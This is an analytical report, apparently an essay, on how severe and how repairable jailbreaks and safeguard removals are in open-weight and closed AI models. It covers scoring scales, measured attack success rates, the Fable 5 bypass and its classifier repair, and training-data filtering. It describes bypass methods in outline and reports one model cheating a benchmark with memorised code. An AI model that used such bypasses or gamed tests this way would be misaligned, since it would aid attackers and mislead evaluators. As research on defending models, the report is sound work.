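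This method is easy to repeat and needs no judgment about what attackers could already do. But it doesn't measure how much capability attackers gain, so it can produce strange rankings. One of 0DIN's standard tests is whether a model will reproduce the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. A jailbreak that reproduced the chapter perfectly on every model, but worked for no other subject, would score 7.0. A jailbreak that got perfect answers on every subject, but from only one of the 31 models 0DIN counts, would score about 6.5, even if that model were the most capable in the world.

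As a crude minimum standard for novelty, 0DIN requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which it considers too easy to break.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, AIVSS covers AI vulnerabilities broadly, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents, and focuses first on AI agents. It is therefore closer to a general successor to CVSS than to a jailbreak scale.

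### Scoring a safeguard removal

Anthropic wrote the CJS scale for jailbreaks, but the same axes can describe safeguard removal. The scores below illustrate this for a hypothetical open-weight model that is good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, after someone has removed its safeguards. They don't come from Anthropic or any other developer, and are based on the assumption that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

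Breadth gets a 4 because a model that no longer refuses will attempt any kind of attack. Ease of weaponization gets a 4 because users can ask for what they want in plain language. Discoverability also gets a 4 because tools for removing safeguards are public and people have downloaded altered models millions of times. These three scores will be about the same for almost any popular open-weight model, so the result depends on capability gain.

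| What the altered model can do | Capability gain | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than existing tools | 0 | Scoring stops | CJS-0 |
| Slightly more than existing tools | 1 | 13 out of 16 | Close to the maximum total |
| Expert-level attacks beyond any existing tool | 4 | 16 out of 16 | CJS-4 |

The score jumps sharply between the first two rows, so two assessors who differ by one point on capability gain could rate the same removal near opposite ends of the scale. Multiplying the sum of the other three scores by the capability gain would make the change more gradual. The second row would then get 12 out of a possible 48.

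The draft also gives little weight to whether anyone can fix the problem. It treats the lack of a near-term fix as only an optional reason to raise the level, even though a developer cannot fix weights that other people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues include patchability among the factors that should determine how much testers publish about a weakness. If patchability were a fifth axis, a jailbreak that a company can block next week would score lower than a safeguard removal that gives attackers the same help for years.

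The score also depends on the order of events. The first public copy of a powerful model without safeguards might deserve CJS-4. Once attackers can download that copy, a second one gives them no new capability and gets CJS-0, although it is just as dangerous. Counting severe removals would therefore be a poor way to judge the risk from open-weight models. It would be better to score the release itself, assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards.

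### How an open-weight release changes other scores

The moving baseline can also lower the score of a closed model's jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak gets a closed model to find vulnerabilities that no other tool can find, so its capability gain is 4. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, and someone removes its safeguards. The closed model's jailbreak now gives attackers nothing new, so its score falls to CJS-0, even if the company hasn't fixed it.

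The UK AI Security Institute estimated that closed models lead open-weight ones by four to eight months, so a jailbreak that unlocks one particular ability in a closed model might often lose its severity within a year, as open-weight models catch up. The lead may be longer in hacking than in general. An attacker may also be unable to afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model, which limits how available the model is to them.

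A poorly defended closed model can have a similar effect. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain for $24, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An attacker who can get the same help from Grok has little reason to pay for the more expensive jailbreak. SpaceXAI could remove that option by strengthening Grok's safeguards, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so an open-weight release raises the baseline permanently.

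Comparing each model with all the others can also hide a danger that they create together. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day and people jailbreak both. Each company could point to the other's model as an existing tool, and both jailbreaks would get CJS-0, even though attackers are better off than they were the day before.

One solution would be to compare every jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date. Another would be to leave other jailbroken models out of the baseline, though this would exaggerate the harm from a jailbreak that adds nothing in practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that may need common practices across the industry. Until developers agree on a baseline, CJS levels from different companies may not be comparable.

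### Who assigns the scores, and what they are good for

A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to choose a baseline that includes many powerful tools. According to Resilient Cyber, when the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic's own tests showed that less capable models could reproduce the reported behavior. That may well have been true, but Anthropic had a strong interest in the result.

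Outsiders who disagree have little leverage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even when FAR.AI tests models for their developers, the companies dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee they will act.

Software has a milder version of the same problem, since NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization submitting a vulnerability has supplied one. But outsiders can often check a CVSS score by examining the program. To check the capability gain from a closed model's jailbreak, they need access to the model and often details the company keeps secret. Open weights make the check easier, because anyone with suitable hardware can test an altered copy against other tools.

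Resilient Cyber argues that an independent organization should maintain the scale and considers OWASP's AIVSS the most natural place for it. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so this recommendation isn't disinterested either.

The same essay's second objection is based on experience with CVSS. Many organizations used severity scores to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, but severity is a poor predictor of which ones attackers will exploit. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC. Another alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to the essay, organizations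 using EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work.

The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because it scores ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how likely an attack is. But it has no axis for whether criminals are actually using a jailbreak. EPSS can make its estimates because security companies observe attacks on many networks. The developer of a closed model could look for jailbreaks in its server logs, but nobody has such logs for privately run copies of an open-weight model. A similar prediction system would therefore be hardest to build for open-weight models, whose failures are also the hardest to repair.

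Resilient Cyber also recommends that scores reflect what a model can reach. The same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. This distinction is useful when the company running the model is the victim. But an attacker who runs the model, as with an altered open-weight copy, decides what to connect it to, so an assessor should assume that the model will have whatever tools the attack requires.

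## How severe are the known failures in open-weight and closed models?

When the safeguards of an open-weight model fail, they tend to fail almost completely. This is also true of some closed models, but not the best-defended ones. How much an attacker gains depends on what the model can do, and open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by several months. Schryen could compare software packages on a single severity score, but safeguard failures have no accepted score yet. It is therefore better to look separately at the share of harmful requests the model answers, how useful its help is, and how many people can get it.

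A safeguard failure is dangerous only if the model complies with harmful requests, gives useful answers, and can be run by many people. A model that answers every request is no threat if its answers are useless, and a very capable model without safeguards matters less if only one person can run it.

### How completely the safeguards fail

The broadest test of safeguard removal covered 21 popular open-weight models. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI could tamper with all of them despite their safeguards. The team's benchmark, TamperBench, covers nine kinds of tampering and adjusts each one to the model. It also checks whether the altered model can still do useful work, because careless tampering can produce a model that never refuses but no longer makes sense.

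Some of the 21 models may give much more harmful help than others after the same treatment, so the result of 21 out of 21 doesn't show that they are equally weak. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of technology, published a pilot benchmark that included two altered model copies already in circulation. They complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

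Large models seem to be vulnerable too. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues removed the safeguards of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for about $500. The altered model apparently kept nearly all its capabilities.

Closed models can fail in a similar way if their developer lets customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes FAR.AI's tests of one open-weight model from DeepSeek and three closed ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fine-tuning could make all four comply with harmful requests, though those models are now old.

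Jailbreak success rates depend more on the attack. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models with a product that Cisco sells. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to its replies. They used another AI model to judge the answers.

| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, conversation |
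|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% |

The rates in conversation range from 26% to 93%, although all eight models are open-weight. Chang and colleagues attribute much of this to the developers' priorities. Meta and Alibaba, for example, left more of the safety work to people who build products with their models. This fits the prediction that the developer's policy matters, at least for jailbreaks. But Gemma 3 1B may have done well partly because, with only about a billion weights, it is too weak to give a detailed harmful answer after a long exchange.

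The single-prompt rates would have predicted the rates in conversation poorly. Gemma had the fourth-highest rate on single prompts but the lowest in conversation. A successful attack in this test is not always severe, because the 102 types of threat include bias, misinformation and leaked hidden instructions as well as malicious code.

Two tests by FAR.AI focused on more dangerous requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under attack, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain and remained almost as capable as before. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber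 attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers added one short, fixed piece of text.

A developer could truthfully advertise that such a model refuses more than 99% of harmful requests. But that rate covers only plainly worded requests, so it doesn't measure severity, which depends on what people can get from the model by other means.

### Which comparisons are on equal terms

High failure rates in open-weight models can't show that openness made the failures worse unless closed models were given the same test. Few studies run the same test on both.

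Tech Against Terrorism put the same questions to 23 open-weight and four closed models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. For another 15%, they warned the user and then gave the content. About a third of the answers offered real help beyond an ordinary web search. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. MiniMax, also open-weight, was close behind. The organization concluded that the main division was not between open and closed models.

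The questions were the same, but the testers asked each one only once and used no jailbreaks. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have looked excellent in such a test. The ranking therefore shows that open-weight developers can train a model to refuse about as reliably as the best closed developers can, but not that the model will still refuse when attacked. Four closed models are also too few to generalize from, and the 23 open-weight models included the two altered copies.

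In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is useful, but the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Anthropic also knows its models' weaknesses and may have trained the models against these techniques.

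| Test | Models | Do open-weight and closed models face the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | 21 open-weight | No, only open-weight models |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 open-weight | No, only open-weight models |
| Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine | Kimi K3.1 Pro | No, the rates are for one open-weight model |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 23 open-weight, 4 closed | Yes for direct requests, but there were no attacks |
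| *Illusory Safety* | 1 open-weight, 3 closed | Largely, for harmful fine-tuning of older models |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 and Claude models | Yes for simple jailbreaks, but one competitor ran the test |

Even when a test uses the same prompts, a closed model usually comes with external filters, while a tester who downloads an open-weight model may run it without any. The comparison is still fair for judging severity, because an attacker who runs the open-weight model can also leave the filters out, though it would be unfair for comparing the skill of the companies' training teams.

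### What a model can do after the failure

A model that no longer refuses is still limited by its capabilities. Dombrowski and colleagues built the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with intact safeguards and the same model without them. They tested the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and found that the gap widens as models get larger.

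As an invented example, suppose that a small and a large model both refuse 90% of dangerous questions. Without safeguards, the small model would answer 20% of the questions correctly and the large one 80%. With safeguards, they answer 2% and 8% correctly. Removing the safeguards adds 18 percentage points for the small model and 72 for the large one, although the safeguards were equally strong. As models become more capable each year, the same removal tool therefore causes more severe failures.

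In 2025, a complete safeguard failure in an open-weight model still added little risk. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test done before the release of gpt-oss that August. Researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, rather than just removing its refusals. It was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for both risks. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss added at most a little capability in biology. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, and the result contributed to its decision to release the model. But the test was harsher than most because it included attackers who make a model more capable, as well as those who only remove its refusals.

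GLM-5.3 is a much more serious case. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities, and in August 2026 the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues compared its ability to build working exploits (attacks that take advantage of a vulnerability) with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

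Those rates are 12% and 14%. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could range from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favor to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several attempts may have targeted the same vulnerability.

Multiplying the bypass rate by the exploit rate gives a rough idea of the difference in severity. If attackers get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and the model then builds a working exploit in 12% of attempts, about 8% to 12% of all attempts produce a working exploit. Mythos Preview is at least as good at building exploits, but an attacker who never gets past its safeguards gets none. The two rates come from different tests, so the product is only illustrative.

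GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. These results and the exploit-building result can both be right, because building one exploit is a much shorter task than planning a whole intrusion and recovering from mistakes.

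On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat Claude Fable 5. But a high score on known vulnerabilities may partly reflect memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a different test, run by Irregular, in which the model had to find faults deliberately inserted into open-source code. Code the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without working out why the change is dangerous, and it will have less of an advantage on private code it has never seen. Irregular found the same behavior in closed models, so it casts doubt on both groups' scores.

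A developer can also limit the severity of a failure by making the model less capable. Moonshot announced on October 24, 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the reduction worked, the 99.4% compliance rate is less alarming for cyberattacks than for chemical and biological weapons. The compliance rate can't show whether it worked, because it measures how often the model gave harmful help, not whether an attack based on that help would succeed.

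### How far a failure spreads

The creator of one safeguard-removal tool gave the Financial Times the best-known figures on altered models: more than 3,500 models and 13 million downloads. The creator has an obvious interest in large numbers. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, but a few popular models probably account for most of the total.

Download counts can exceed the number of users because one person may download the same model several times, and automated systems also download models. The 13 million downloads roughly equal four months of downloads for one popular original model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Many people who want an altered model have harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or doing security research. However, the count covers only one tool and leaves out copies that people share privately.

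It also doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones, which matters because the strongest are the hardest to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion weights, which take up 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. The most widely shared altered models are therefore likely to be small, and Dombrowski and colleagues found the smallest safety gaps in small models.

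Hardware limits how many people can run a model, but one group with rented servers could offer an altered model to anyone with an internet connection. A criminal organization or a government could also easily afford the machines.

A jailbreak of a closed model can spread faster at first, because anyone with an account can copy a published prompt and run it on the company's hardware. But the company can check its logs and suspend accounts, whereas the count of 13 million downloads doesn't show what people did with the altered copies.

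### Does openness change severity?

The second prediction from the software studies was that openness does not affect severity when models are equally capable. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are nearly equally capable, at least at building exploits. Simple attacks usually worked on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models, so in this case the open-weight failure was clearly more severe.

Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish a rule, especially since Claude's safeguards are among the strongest and GLM-5.3's seem weak even for an open-weight model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of jailbreaking closed models varied more than a hundredfold, so the result could have been close to a tie with a different closed model. For jailbreaks, then, open-weight models overlap with poorly defended closed models, and the prediction is partly right.

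The prediction is less accurate for safeguard removal. Testers could alter all 21 open-weight models, and there is no reason to think a careful developer could have prevented this with current methods. Outsiders can do the same to a closed model only if its owner sells fine-tuning and doesn't notice what the customer is doing.

Supporters of open weights can accept all this and still argue that the failures do less harm, because open-weight models are behind closed ones. A complete failure in a weaker model may give attackers less than a partial failure in a stronger one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has measured the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking.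 The lag was about six months overall and four months in hacking. NIST also estimated a lag of about four months for GLM-5.3.

A month of lag can mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that four publicly available closed models had completed the whole attack in earlier tests.

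Whether the lag protects anyone depends on what else attackers can break. Suppose that models improve by one point a month and that the best closed model is at 20 points. Attackers can already jailbreak a weaker closed model at 14 points. The table shows how much they gain when someone removes the safeguards of the best open-weight model. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Can attackers jailbreak the best closed model? | Lag of the open-weight model | Best model they can use before the removal | Best model they can use after it | Gain |
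|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 months | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No | 8 months | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| No | 4 months | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| No | 1 month | 14 | 19 | 5 |

If attackers can easily jailbreak the best closed model, the open-weight failure gives them nothing new, and the closed model's failure is more severe. If the best closed models resist jailbreaks, the open-weight failure matters once the open-weight model becomes more capable than the closed models with weak safeguards. Stronger safeguards on closed models therefore make open-weight failures more important, even if the open-weight models don't change.

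In mid-2026 the situation was probably between these extremes. The best-defended closed models resisted most attacks, though the UK institute's experts still broke them, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increased malicious actors' hacking capability. That would follow if GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than the closed models that anyone can jailbreak cheaply, but their tests compare it with Claude, not with those models.

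The lag also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms. An open-weight model that is four months behind can do roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier. That was reassuring for gpt-oss in 2025, but it is less so for GLM-5.3, because Anthropic considered a similar ability too dangerous for general release in April 2026. The delay did help somewhat, because defenders in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities first. But it helps only to the extent that people patch what the defenders find before attackers get an equally good model.

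### Potential and documented harm

Most of these results describe what models can do under test conditions, which are often easier than real ones. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked was designed with a path through it. No defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI and the UK institute concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access, but they did not test it against an actively defended network.

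In biology, AI models' written answers can look more useful than they prove to be in a laboratory. Tech Against Terrorism found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a competent person could find online. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, or roughly four people and five people respectively.

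The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success, made no difference or helped substantially. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. It is still a good reason not to assume that a 99% compliance rate means 99% of users could carry out the attack.

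Documented harm from open-weight safeguard failures is scarce. Blanco cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert as observing that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. In VulnCheck's data, the median delay between the publication of a software vulnerability and its first known exploitation was 80 days, and those attackers didn't first have to set up a large AI model.

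Attacks are also harder to trace to open-weight models. Investigators may find an attacker's tools on a victim's network without learning which model wrote them. The developer of a closed model can match an attack to its own logs and publish a report, so public cases will tend to involve closed models even if criminals use both kinds equally often.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of incidents in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack. By July 2026, the list contained more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Those totals don't separate open-weight from closed models or show how often a safeguard failed, and some of the attackers might have done the same without AI.

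## Can a safeguard failure be repaired once it is known?

A company that runs a closed model can block a known jailbreak for all its users at once, or switch the model off while it works on a repair. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies that people have downloaded. Some open-weight developers therefore try to limit the dangerous knowledge in a model before they release it. In small experiments, this made the knowledge much harder to restore, but an attacker who already had suitable data would still have needed less than $100 of computing time.

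### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a closed model involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, small AI systems outside the model that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

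Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration heard about the finding partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Fortune also reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

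On the evening of Friday, June 12, the government imposed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and that the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

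The public could therefore have used this jailbreak for at most three days, and the repair was ready 18 days after the suspension. A software vendor usually can't suspend its customers' copies in the same way while it writes a patch.

Anthropic would probably not have withdrawn the model without the export control order, since it considered the finding minor. Software vendors patch faster when somebody publishes a vulnerability, but an export control puts much stronger pressure on a company than publication does. Most jailbreaks of closed models never lead to comparable pressure, so 18 days isn't a good estimate of how long a typical repair takes.

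### Was the finding severe?

Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Fortune. Their reported reasoning, according to CyberScoop, was that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic disagreed. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these findings are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

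Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. She argues that the researchers asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer them. Moussouris has advised the government on cybersecurity and is well qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

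Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because showing that weaker models can find the same faults doesn't establish what Fable 5 would have found in other code. The officials may have been worried about what a foreign intelligence service could do with more time. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement would be important evidence because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but the account of that agreement comes from Anthropic.

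Part of the disagreement is about what a safeguard is for. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique got requests in this margin through, but did not reach the dangerous behavior beyond it. A less cautious company might have allowed the same requests from the start, in which case the technique would not have counted as a jailbreak.

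Software has no close equivalent. Whether an outsider can read a private file doesn't usually depend on how cautiously the vendor wrote its rules.

### The cost in harmless requests

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model, so the user still gets an answer.

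Anthropic gives no figure for the extra blocked requests, but a hypothetical example shows why the number can be large. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. The old filter catches 90 of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter filter catches 99 but wrongly blocks 2%. The stricter filter therefore stops nine more malicious requests a day and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones, or more than 1,000 for each additional malicious request stopped.

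Fixing a software vulnerability seldom requires taking something useful away from honest users, although a patch can inconvenience them, for example by breaking another feature. Blocking hacking requests can deny defenders useful help, because they may want the same answer as attackers and the filter's only input is the request.

Mistakenly blocking harmless requests also limits how many repairs a company can make. If every newly reported jailbreak makes the filters a little stricter, the model gradually becomes less useful for ordinary programming, and customers may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic plans to refine the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, which would be a second repair.

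### Blocking a technique and removing a fault

A good software patch removes the cause of the problem. Suppose a program copies a user's input into a fixed-size space without checking its length, and attackers take over the machine by sending more than fits. Once a programmer adds the missing check, the program rejects any input that is too long, however the attacker disguises it. Programmers sometimes get patches wrong, as Li and Paxson found, but a complete fix is possible.

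Anthropic's repair leaves the cause in place, because the underlying model can still find and exploit vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing's partners want the model for that ability. The classifier was trained on examples to recognize requests for that kind of help, so an attacker who words the request differently may get past it. The repair resembles adding a signature to an intrusion detection system without fixing the vulnerable program.

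The figure of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Even for that technique, a small failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If 1% of attempts succeeded, each independently of the others, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In practice, attempts with similar wording tend to fail together, and a company can suspend an account that keeps triggering its filters.

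Anthropic writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and that it aims to find the serious ones before criminals do. No universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was known when the model returned.

A fix to a closed model reaches all users on the same day, because everyone uses the company's copy and nobody has to install the repair. This is a large advantage over ordinary software, where fixes reach users slowly, although those fixes are more complete.

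### An old jailbreak in a new open-weight model

The best evidence on repair in open-weight models comes from a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that FAR.AI published in May 2026. Struppek and colleagues took a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and tried it unchanged on V4-Pro. It worked on 100% of their harmful requests, and they put the effort at about 15 minutes. Two further attacks, which took roughly 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

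The researchers used DeepSeek's own servers, not a downloaded copy. To stop the old jailbreak, DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro against it before the release or, as Anthropic did, placed a filter in front of the model on its servers. Publishing the weights doesn't prevent a company from doing either. The finding is therefore mainly evidence about DeepSeek's policy rather than about openness, and it fits the company's earlier reply to CERT that a jailbreak was not a vulnerability in its system.

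A study modeled on Schryen's would miss jailbreaks that carry over from one model version to the next, because Schryen's timing figures leave out vulnerabilities published before a version's release. Such a study would not count a jailbreak published for V3.2 as a failure of V4-Pro, although the jailbreak presumably worked on V4-Pro the day it came out.

Because DeepSeek released its weights openly, people who downloaded them could keep using the old version even if DeepSeek now trained one that resisted all three attacks. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer serving it, but that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

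How far a repair reaches depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who decides on the repair | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the company's servers | The company | At once, for everyone |
| Open-weight model on its developer's servers | The developer | At once, but only for that service |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | The host | When the host acts, if it does |
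| Private copy | Whoever holds the copy | When that person wants it |

The third row covers many ordinary users, because few people own the hardware for the largest models. The same weights can be available with a filter from one host and without one from another. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with its filter active and on another company's servers with no such filter. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the filter. If the developer improves its filter, customers of the second host get no benefit, and an attacker can choose that host.

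Persuading a few large hosts to run filters might still stop many casual attackers, but it wouldn't stop a group that runs the model itself on rented servers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can't recall published weights, so the best time to act is before release. They can try to filter harmful knowledge out of the training data, because a model that never learned how to do something can't explain it, even after someone removes its refusals.

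O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). One model was trained on the full data and the others on filtered versions. The full filter had two stages. A simple program found documents that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and a classifier then checked whether their content was of concern. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest filter used only the first stage and removed every document it flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

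O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer on this test gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess correctly from the options alone, and also used a version that doesn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no loss.

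The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology texts. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defenses, which developers apply after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them also stopped working when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia text, so an honest user could remove it by accident. The same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

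### What filtering doesn't prevent

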